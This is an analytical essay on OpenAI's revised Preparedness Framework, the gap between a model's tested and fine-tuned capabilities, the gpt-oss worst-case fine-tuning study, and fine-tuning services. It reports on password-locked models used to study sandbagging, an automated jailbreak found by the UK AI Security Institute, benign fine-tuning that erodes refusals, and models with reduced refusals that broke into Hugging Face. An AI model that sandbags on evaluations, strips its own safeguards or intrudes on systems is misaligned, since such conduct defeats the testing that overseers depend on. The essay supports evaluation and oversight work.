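Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so this is a substantial concession. If he is right, testing versions tuned for misuse matters least for API-only models, which is where OpenAI cut its promise most. But his argument does not cover stolen weights, because the company can't withdraw a copy that someone else holds. It is also less convincing for biological weapons than for hacking, because the first successful misuse of a model to build such a weapon could be a disaster.

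Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's intention to match its tests to the conditions real attackers would face. But he pointed out that such a test clears a model only under specific conditions, which the company should state. For example, OpenAI might say that a model stays below a threshold as long as customers cannot fine-tune it, certain safeguards are in place, and scaffolding is no better than it is now. If one of these conditions changes, the company has to test the model again.

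This improvement would require only a few extra sentences in each system card, and readers would then know which results did not cover fine-tuning. It would work well for conditions that OpenAI controls, such as whether to open a fine-tuning service. Scaffolding is harder because outsiders keep improving it, and OpenAI would have to decide when it had improved enough to justify a new test. The method does not work for theft, because the thieves would already have the model by the time OpenAI retested it.

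### The argument in full

The critics do not set out their case as a formal argument, but for misuse-tuned versions it amounts to this:

1. A developer should choose its protections according to the worst that someone could realistically do with a model, including after stealing it.
2. Training a model for a dangerous task can make it much better at that task than a helpful-only version with good prompts and tools.
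3. People who intend harm could make or obtain a version with this training.
4. The developer cannot reliably estimate what that version could do from tests of the original model.
5. Therefore, the developer should make such a version itself and test it before deciding how to protect the model.

The first premise is a judgement about how cautious a developer should be. OpenAI's aim in version 2, to measure what an attacker could get from the model it intends to release, is fairly close to it. The disagreement is mostly about which attacks are realistic and how much they could achieve. It depends on three factual questions:

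- **How much does fine-tuning add?** If a helpful-only version already does nearly as well as a tuned one, the extra test costs a lot and reveals little. The answer could easily differ between biology and hacking, or between a model that has had little training on a task and one that has had a great deal.
- **Can outsiders reach that capability?** With open weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try. With a fine-tuning API, it depends on what the service lets customers train and how well the developer detects misuse. If there is no such service, an attacker would have to steal the weights or find another way to get a similar model.
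- **Does a parent's result carry over?** For a misuse-tuned copy, this means asking whether a test of the original, plus a safety buffer, is good enough. For a distilled or updated model, it means asking whether the developer can rely on the parent's test instead of running a new one.

The critics' case for testing models fine-tuned for misuse is strongest if fine-tuning adds a lot of capability, outsiders can achieve the same result, and the original model's score is a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's. If any of these is false, the case is much weaker, although Adler's point about sandbagging would still give developers a reason to fine-tune some copies.

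The case for testing derivative versions depends on fewer assumptions than the case for testing misuse-tuned copies. When OpenAI distils a model and sells access to it, no attacker has to retrain or steal anything, so the only remaining question is whether the parent model's test result also applies to the new version. Critics could therefore be wrong about misuse-tuned copies and still be right to object to footnote 6, under which most models derived from a cleared one ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

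## Why OpenAI fits its tests to what an attacker can reach

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Adler's criticism directly or published a defence of its decision to drop the promise. But it explained its general approach to testing in version 2 and in later posts, and that approach supports a reasonable case for the change. A few other reasons could also support it, though OpenAI has not given them.

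### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's main reason is the standard in section 3.1, that a test should approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get from the model OpenAI intends to release. Suppose someone wants help with a biological weapon and has only a ChatGPT account and API access. They can rephrase their questions, look for a jailbreak and build scaffolding, but they can't change the weights. A version that almost never refuses, run with the best scaffolding available, should do at least as well as anything they can get. It will probably do better, because a jailbreak may work only some of the time and OpenAI may ban the account. Testing a copy trained on laboratory protocols would measure a capability this person can't reach.

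OpenAI stated the standard and gave open weights as its example of when to fine-tune. The obvious inference is that API-only models don't need to be tested with copies fine-tuned for misuse.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to outside testers. It recommends testing with the tools, scaffolding and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use", and says that tests of safeguards should match the adversary. It also warns that too large a budget could make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. An inflated result could lead OpenAI to add stricter filters, which would block more questions from legitimate biologists and security researchers.

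The playbook's examples suggest that attackers can do a lot without access to a model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The institute's experts also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had provided. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to write software that applied the jailbreak automatically.

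These results support OpenAI's emphasis on scaffolding. But in the same post, OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and doesn't mention fine-tuning. A critic could say that leaving out fine-tuning is such a failure, unless the developer makes clear that the result applies only to people who can't retrain the model.

The second reason is speed. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It would use deeper checks, such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts, to see whether the automated tests were measuring the right things. Copies fine-tuned for misuse are hard to fit into such a schedule. However, the same premise supports the critics' case, because if OpenAI can unlock new capabilities with relatively little training,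 a skilled attacker with the weights might be able to do so too.

OpenAI also treats any one-time result as a lower bound and says it takes this uncertainty into account, but doesn't say how. In version 2, it suggests using "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results, which is close to the safety buffer Stein-Perlman wanted, but only for sandbagging. The same method would work for the possible gain from fine-tuning and would cost much less than training a copy for every model.

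Finally, OpenAI wanted to put more effort into safeguards. It wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy without protections because of their limitations, but that this would soon change. If a developer treats a model as High and protects it accordingly, the exact test score matters less. But the score still matters for a model that OpenAI has rated below High, because that rating is the reason for not adding the protections.

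### What OpenAI told the press

OpenAI's closest reply on fine-tuning predates the revision and comes from its response to the *Financial Times* report. According to The Decoder's paraphrase, the company said there was no standardised requirement for processes like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them transparently. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Outsource Accelerator's summary of the same report, adds that OpenAI acknowledged using automation to make its tests more efficient but insisted that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

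No industry standard required fine-tuning, but OpenAI's own framework did, and it was still in force that day. The lack of a common standard therefore doesn't answer Adler, who told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not following through on its commitment, "the public deserves to know". Automation is a better answer to the complaint about shorter testing periods, but it doesn't show what a model could do after further training.

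After the revision, OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*) that the new framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". This helps explain why the company moved persuasion out of the framework. It doesn't explain the change to fine-tuning, because the misuse-tuned copies were for measuring catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The article does not mention fine-tuning.

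A spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* was equally general, calling OpenAI's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggesting it was not "very fair" to describe its testing as reduced.

### Cost, danger and distance from the threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI did not justify the change by pointing to the resources that testing requires, though it could have. Seven months later, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss as "resource-intensive". OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. The review alone took several weeks.

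When OpenAI announced version 2, it listed six releases for which it had published test results, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Tuning a separate copy of each release for each of the beta's four risk areas would have meant making 24 copies. OpenAI could have saved some work where two products shared a model, but it would still have needed a lot of time from specialists who had other tests to run.

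OpenAI could also have argued that misuse-tuned copies are dangerous to make and keep. A thief who stole a copy tuned for biology would not need to train one, and a copy tuned for hacking might do damage during the test itself. The second risk became much more concrete in July 2026, when models that OpenAI had given "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" broke into Hugging Face. The incident can't have influenced a decision made in 2025, but it is a good reason for caution now.

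Dropping tuned copies leaves OpenAI with much of the same danger, so the danger is a limited argument for version 2 of the framework. OpenAI still promises to test model versions that almost never refuse, and those need strong containment too. A tuned copy would need even stronger containment, but OpenAI could delete it after the test.

The best of the unstated reasons, in my reading of the incentives a careful developer faces, would be that the test is often worthless.

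If a model scores 10% on a proxy test and the danger threshold is 70%, a fine-tuned copy that scores 25% is still below the threshold. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or hacking.

But this reason was already weakening when OpenAI revised the framework. Obsolete noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had each found their best models close to giving non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons. Testing a tuned copy is most useful when a model is just below a threshold, because a modest gain would change its rating. Mowshowitz, on a related point, accepts automated tests as inevitable but thinks it very unwise to rely on them alone near the borderline.

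Cost and distance from the threshold are therefore better reasons for a narrower promise than for no promise. OpenAI could have committed to fine-tuning and testing a copy whenever a model came within a set margin of the High or Critical threshold. That would have avoided most of the wasted work and kept the test for cases where it could affect a decision.

### When an attacker could reach more

OpenAI's argument from access fails if outsiders can retrain the model, or something close to it, through a fine-tuning API, theft or copying.

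The first route was open when OpenAI published version 2, but the company is now closing it. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages and end new training jobs for existing customers by January 2027. OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, says the company is moving its fine-tuning instructions into legacy documentation. The closure strengthens the argument from access for future models. But OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure. It told customers that newer models had reduced the need for fine-tuning, so it could reopen the service if demand returned.

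Theft of a model's weights is a harder problem for OpenAI because its reasoning becomes circular. The tests are supposed to help OpenAI decide how well to guard the weights. If it leaves out fine-tuning because it expects no one to steal them, it may underestimate what the model can do and so guard the weights less well.

OpenAI says that large-scale adversarial fine-tuning takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations have, so it could reply that most thieves couldn't make full use of stolen weights. This is a fair point about small criminal groups, but it is much less reassuring about a state intelligence service, which is among the likelier thieves and could hire the experts.

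OpenAI would do better to test against different attackers for different decisions. When it chooses filters for its API, it can reasonably test what an API user could extract. When it decides how well to guard the weights, it should assume that someone has stolen them and can fine-tune them. If customers can't fine-tune the model, the misuse-tuned copy is unnecessary for the first decision, but it is still relevant to the second.

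Copying is the least certain route. An attacker could train an open-weight model on answers collected through the API, then fine-tune it for misuse. The copy would probably be weaker than the original, and OpenAI's filters should keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data. The attacker might still transfer general skill at planning or programming and add specialist material from elsewhere. Testing a version of OpenAI's own model fine-tuned for misuse would give only a rough upper estimate of this risk, so copying is a weaker reason than theft for making one.

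### Derivative versions need a separate argument

The argument from access does not support footnote 6's presumption about derived models. Section 3.1 sets the standard as what an attacker could extract from "the deployment candidate model". When OpenAI sells a distilled model, that model is the deployment candidate, so the standard on its own is a reason to test it.

OpenAI must instead assume that a result for the parent also holds for the derivative. It has not published an argument for this, but one is easy to construct. A quantized copy contains the same knowledge as its parent at lower precision, and a distilled model is usually smaller than its teacher, so neither should normally be more dangerous than the original model. The argument is less convincing for fine-tuned models and updates, because the extra training is often meant to make the model better at something.

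The need for speed gives OpenAI little reason to rely on a presumption here either. It built its automated tests to run often, and running them on a small model should be cheap. Cost is a serious objection to training misuse-tuned copies of every derivative, but a weak one to running existing tests on each.

### The missing entry in the change log

None of these reasons explains why OpenAI left the change out of its log. It could have said in one sentence that it would now fine-tune for misuse only where attackers were likely to have fine-tuning access, which would have presented the change as a considered decision.

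This may have been an oversight. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, had been closely involved in preparing version 2 but moved to another role a few weeks before it came out. OpenAI had also recently put the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Agarwal, in charge of all governance of this work. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

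OpenAI may also have seen the new wording as a clarification, since it still allows fine-tuning as one technique among several. But the *Financial Times* had asked the company about this commitment only days earlier and received an answer, so at least some people at OpenAI knew that outsiders cared about it, though they may not have been the people who wrote the log.

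## How much more a model can do once it is fine-tuned for a dangerous task

The critics' case for testing model copies fine-tuned for misuse depends partly on how much fine-tuning adds to a model's dangerous capabilities. The most useful evidence is OpenAI's August 2025 gpt-oss study, which measured this for biology and hacking.

### The elicitation gap

Let S be a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, and S* the score it would get after the best elicitation available. The elicitation gap, g, is the difference:

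g = S* − S

Let T be the score at which the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The test rules out that level only if

S + g < T

This follows from the definition, because S + g equals S*, the score a capable attacker could reach. The developer gets S from the test but has to measure g separately or estimate it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 60% and a helpful-only version of the model scores 48%. The developer can clear the model if fine-tuning would add 5 points, bringing the score to 53%, but not if it would add 15, bringing it to 63%. The developer can't tell from the 48% score how much fine-tuning would add, so it needs to find out whether training could add the 12 points needed to reach the threshold.

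The gap also depends on which version the developer starts from. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model scores 0% because it refuses to answer, 45% once it stops refusing, 50% with a web browser, and 53% after training on the task. Someone could truthfully report a gain of 53 points over the ordinary model or 3 points over the helpful-only version with a browser. Only the 3 points matter for Adler's argument, because version 2 of OpenAI's framework still requires testing without refusals and with the best scaffolding.

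### How OpenAI set up the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues worked with the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies for biology and hacking but not for AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI chose the first two because it saw a plausible chance that fine-tuning could bring the model to the framework's High level in them. The model's ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so the researchers expected fine-tuning to add little in self-improvement. That is plausible, but they did not test it, although the study was meant to measure such gains rather than assume them.

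The researchers trained both copies further with reinforcement learning, using the same internal software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. The biology copy's training data included public question sets, in-house material on tacit knowledge (what laboratory workers know but rarely write down) and browsing data from Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool. The researchers trained the hacking copy on 264 competition puzzles and blocked websites that contained the solutions, so that the model couldn't look them up.

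The simulated attacker's seven-figure computing budget was large compared with the cost of training the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, so an attacker at the upper end of the seven-figure range could spend more on tuning than OpenAI spent on that training run. But Wallace and colleagues don't give the computing time of their own tuning runs, and OpenAI put off estimating what such an attack would cost, so it is hard to judge whether a richer or more patient attacker would get much further.

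The researchers compared the tuned copies with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a more capable model that OpenAI offers only through its products and API. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a copy that scored below o3 would presumably be below High as well. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary version for the hacking tests, since it refused only 0.7% of the time.

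The study tuned gpt-oss for misuse but did not do the same to the comparison models. This makes the comparison with the Chinese models more cautious, because it probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. It also means the study doesn't show what a tuned o3 could do, which is what someone worried about OpenAI's closed models would most like to know.

### Results in biology

The copy of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology improved substantially on many tests during training, partly because it stopped refusing to answer. On the long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the tuned copy passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to training the model not to refuse and giving it a browser.

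The table shows how the tuned copies scored on OpenAI's main tests in both areas. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. A consensus baseline is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
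| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | About equal |
| ProtocolQA: finding faults in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (stricter baseline) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding faults in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |
| Professional hacking puzzles | None | No comparison | 3 points below |
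| Simulated networks, without hints | None | No comparison | Both 0% |

Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned copy one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI reports in the model card that o3 was still the best. The results probably differ because the researchers tested a near-final checkpoint and the card uses the release version. A one-point difference is also well within the noise.

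The results on laboratory procedures are the most informative about task-specific training. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding faults in procedures, so the researchers trained it on procedures with planted errors. The tuned copy still did worse than the experts. The researchers also wrote a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The tuned copy also did worse than the experts on this test, although both it and the ordinary gpt-oss beat the Chinese models.

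SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. This is a little less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, where o3 usually scored higher. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks, and judged it less reliable than o3 overall.

Wallace and colleagues examined two other ways to raise the model's biology scores. Having the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking its most common answer didn't help. To see whether more biology in the pre-training data might help, they compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose pre-training data contained about twice as much biology. After the same refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

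That suggests an attacker would not make quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. But the evidence is indirect, because the comparison concerned the amount of biology in the original training, whereas an attacker would pick the most useful documents. The researchers say that restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out might produce further gains.

### Results in hacking

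Fine-tuning improved hacking ability even less. The tuned copy scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, where a model must plan an attack and carry it out in steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals made no difference because the ordinary gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. The browser hardly helped either. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools, and dropping promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general work of this kind, so training on a few hundred hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems.

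The researchers also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and tried scaffolding in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

They then estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again, using this formula:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

P(k) is the share of puzzles the model solves at least once in k attempts, and p is its chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α accounts for how a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. If the attempts are independent, α is 1. With invented values of p = 10% and 12 attempts, the model would solve about 72% of the puzzles if α were 1, but only 31% if α were 0.5.

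After fitting the formula to the real scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think this could be feasible for a well-funded attacker working offline, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. The size of g also depends on how many attempts a tester allows. A tester who allows 12 will measure a very different gap from one who allows 367, even with the same model weights.

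### How far the study reached the worst case

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High.

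OpenAI calls the hacking scores likely lower bounds in the model card, which is a better description than the "worst-case" in the study's title. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, with many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had done better with systems that divide a task among several agents. Some scores had confidence intervals several points wide. Most of these problems would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

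METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for instance, to apply best-of-several scaffolding to every test because it expected little extra gain. METR (2025) submitted 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR's table shows eight.

The review improved the study. METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the procedures with planted errors. METR also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

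But OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. The reviewers first received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a copy of o4-mini tuned for misuse, so they commented on the method before OpenAI applied their advice to gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

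METR also points out that the threat model left out attackers and well-meaning companies with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the result, which someone else could then build on. This seems a serious omission for an open-weight model, since only one organisation has to do the expensive work before everyone can use it.

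METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold, T. It had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and it reports that OpenAI has not published any. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning that it had set them before seeing the results, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see roughly what S + g is for gpt-oss, but they can't compare it with T. They have to use o3 as a stand-in for T and accept OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High.

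Even the published baselines are a little unclear. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, while the model card lists it as the experts' consensus. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion for gpt-oss, which scored below 54%, but it could matter for a model that scored 50%.

### Hidden skills and new skills

The gpt-oss study shows how much its methods added to the model's abilities, but not how much they missed, because nobody knows the most the model could do. Older studies avoid this problem by deliberately hiding a skill in a model, so the researchers know what there is to recover.

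*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes language models trained to perform well on a task only if the prompt contained a password. Without the password, they imitated a weaker model. The score with the password is S* and the score without it is S, so the researchers knew the size of the gap in advance. They then tested whether a given method, such as fine-tuning, would close the gap without the password. It often did, sometimes with only a few good examples of the task.

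Developers can underestimate a model's abilities if they test it only with prompts. A locked model can look weak when prompted, but a small amount of training brings the skill back. This also gives some support to Adler's idea that fine-tuning could expose sandbagging, since a locked model behaves roughly as a sandbagging one would.

The researchers caution that their results may not fully apply to real models. A skill may be harder to bring out if nobody deliberately trained it in first. Reinforcement learning can reward a skill only if the model shows it at least occasionally, and a real model might never try the right approach. The results also depend on how well the researchers locked the skill away.

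A more important limit is that the locked models were designed to test whether a method can reveal skills that the right prompt would also reveal, so they aren't evidence about skills the model never had. Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden skill or teach a new one, and tuning a copy for misuse may do both. If a model refuses or sandbags, the gap between its performance before and after fine-tuning can be enormous and take little effort to close. If it lacks the skill, the attacker needs good data and a lot of computing time, and may still fail, as OpenAI did with laboratory procedures.

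The difference between removing refusals and teaching new abilities largely explains why some gains were large and others small. Scores on the long-form biology questions rose from zero mostly because the model stopped refusing. The model still fell short of experts on laboratory procedures, and its hacking results stayed flat, because fine-tuning was trying to teach it things it could not yet do. Fine-tuning can sometimes teach a narrow skill, as it did with GPT-4o on one biological task. That single result may not be typical, but the gpt-oss results may not be typical either.

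### What this implies for models behind an API

The gpt-oss results mostly support OpenAI's position on models it keeps on its own servers. If most of the gain comes from removing refusals and adding a browser, the tests that version 2 still requires will measure most of it. OpenAI's other reasoning models presumably had at least as much general reinforcement learning as gpt-oss, so they too may have little left to gain easily from further training.

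The ordinary gpt-oss could already use a browser, and the researchers trained it to use one better. Some of the gain they attribute to browsing may therefore have come from fine-tuning, and a tester who only switches the browser on might miss that part.

The larger problem is how close a model already is to the threshold. According to METR, o3 was close to High in biology. It had beaten the expert baselines on three of four tests, all but ProtocolQA, so even a small gain from fine-tuning could change its rating. The gpt-oss study cannot rule this out, because its tuned copy started from a weaker model. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The High safeguards were already in place for that model, so a tuned copy would have been more useful for judging how far it was from Critical.

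The hacking result may also be out of date. Fine-tuning on puzzles did little for gpt-oss because the model kept failing at basic things such as managing its time. A model that has overcome those problems might gain more from specialist training, because its main limitation would then be a lack of hacking skill. This is speculative, and a strong model might instead gain less if general training had already taught it nearly everything a specialist course would. But OpenAI's concern in August 2026 about Critical hacking capability in Astra shows how much its models have advanced since one scored 0% on simulated networks. A year-old measurement of g on a much weaker model is a poor basis for deciding how carefully to guard Astra's weights.

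OpenAI can make this measurement on a closed model, since it tuned o4-mini for misuse while preparing the gpt-oss study. It could do the same for one model close to a threshold and publish three scores: helpful-only, helpful-only with tools, and tuned for the task. If the last two were nearly equal in both biology and hacking, critics would have much less reason to object. If they were ten points apart, OpenAI would at least know how large a safety buffer to add for the models it doesn't tune.

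## What customers can change through a fine-tuning service

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still let outsiders retrain it through a fine-tuning API. How much customers can change depends on which models the company offers, what kinds of training it allows, and what it checks before and after training.

### From upload to training

The provider may first check the customer's identity. To use OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, someone at the organisation had to upload pictures of their ID and face, according to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post for AI safety researchers.

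The customer then uploads a file of examples. OpenAI requires at least 10 and recommends starting with 50, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. In December 2025, Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models.

Software then screens the data. OpenAI's screening begins when the customer starts a training job, according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, described a screening for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm that cancelled the job if it found material above a set severity.

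If the data passes, the provider trains the model by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers supplied by the customer. For preference tuning, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each pair. For reinforcement learning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a short program or another model that scores each attempt.

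Reinforcement fine-tuning looks the most useful for someone who wants a model to gain new dangerous abilities, because it rewards success and doesn't require the customer to know the answers. But OpenAI warns customers that it can't improve a model with a 0% success rate on a task. It could make an unreliable skill reliable, but it probably couldn't have helped a model like gpt-oss on the simulated networks, where gpt-oss never succeeded without hints.

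Many services also train only a small add-on to the weights. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names the technique, low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's square tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the provider leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so the provider trains 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%, which makes training cheap. The research on side effects suggests that customers can change a model's behaviour a great deal even with very small corrections.

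### Checks on the finished model

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of content, including hate, sexual material, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice, such as how to shoplift. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. The customer can then change the training data and try again. Customers can also pause a reinforcement fine-tuning job and use the partly trained model, but only after it has gone through safety screening.

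Microsoft tested the finished model by simulating conversations with it and scoring the answers in the same four categories as the data check. Customers could not change the thresholds. Microsoft kept only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, and did not store the training data in connection with the test. This is good for customers' privacy, but it leaves Microsoft with little information about the kinds of models they have been making.

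Google is harder to assess because its December 2025 overview of Gemini tuning doesn't mention safety screening of the data or the finished model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, but the customer picks what to measure, and the example is fluency. Google may well run checks it doesn't describe in these documents.

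The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe measure whether a model produces objectionable text, not whether it has dangerous capabilities. A model that had become much better at fixing failed laboratory procedures could pass in all 13 of OpenAI's categories if it answered politely and refused obviously criminal requests.

### Which models customers can train in late 2026

The strongest models are mostly out of reach. The documentation is of different ages, and the Amazon entry is the oldest.

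| Provider and date | Closed models that customers can train | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only | Examples, preferences |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their small versions and o4-mini; GPT-5 with restricted access | Examples, preferences, graded reinforcement |
| Google, July 2026 | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples, preferences |
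| Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon's Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024 | Examples; graded reinforcement for Nova 2 Lite |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It excluded new organisations on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that. A customer who trains one of these models on the last permitted day would normally have about a week to use it.

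OpenAI seems to have stopped offering reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on graded responses. It offered this only for o4-mini, which its *Deprecations* page scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's guides don't list any GPT-5 or GPT-6 models that customers can fine-tune.

Microsoft, by contrast, extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its current customers and advertised itself as the only provider that would still offer it from April 2026. It also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability in May. The GPT-5 service matters more than any fine-tuning OpenAI still sells directly, because OpenAI decided in its August 2025 system card to treat GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology.

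Google's newest models reach its tuning service late. In April 2026, one customer complained in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no Gemini 3 model was available yet. By July, Google was using Gemini 3.5 Flash as its worked example for tuning. For models that reason before answering, Google recommends turning the reasoning down or off for tuned tasks, because supervised tuning teaches the model to skip it. This kind of tuning suits a business that wants consistent summaries, but it looks like a poor way to make a model better at long, difficult work such as planning a cyberattack.

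Outsiders can retrain some closed models, but as of late 2026 the documented choices are mainly older models, small models, and GPT-5 for customers Microsoft has given access.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Customers can also damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model gave clearly harmful answers to 5.5% of 330 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 31.8% afterwards. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also raised the rate for Llama 2, an open-weight model, from 0.3% to 16.1%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

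This is probably because refusal is a fairly shallow behavior. Every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows the model doing what the user asks, and some of that compliance carries over to requests it used to decline.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is out of date, but later studies found the same effect in newer models. *What is in Your "Safe" Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that the effect depends heavily on which harmless examples are used. After training on 100 of the most damaging ones, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen data. Customers cannot easily tell which kind they have uploaded.

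*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) again found weaker refusals after harmless training. It also found that trivial changes to the training set-up could shift safety scores considerably. This is a problem for a provider that tests each model once against a fixed threshold, because a borderline model might pass on one run and fail on the next.

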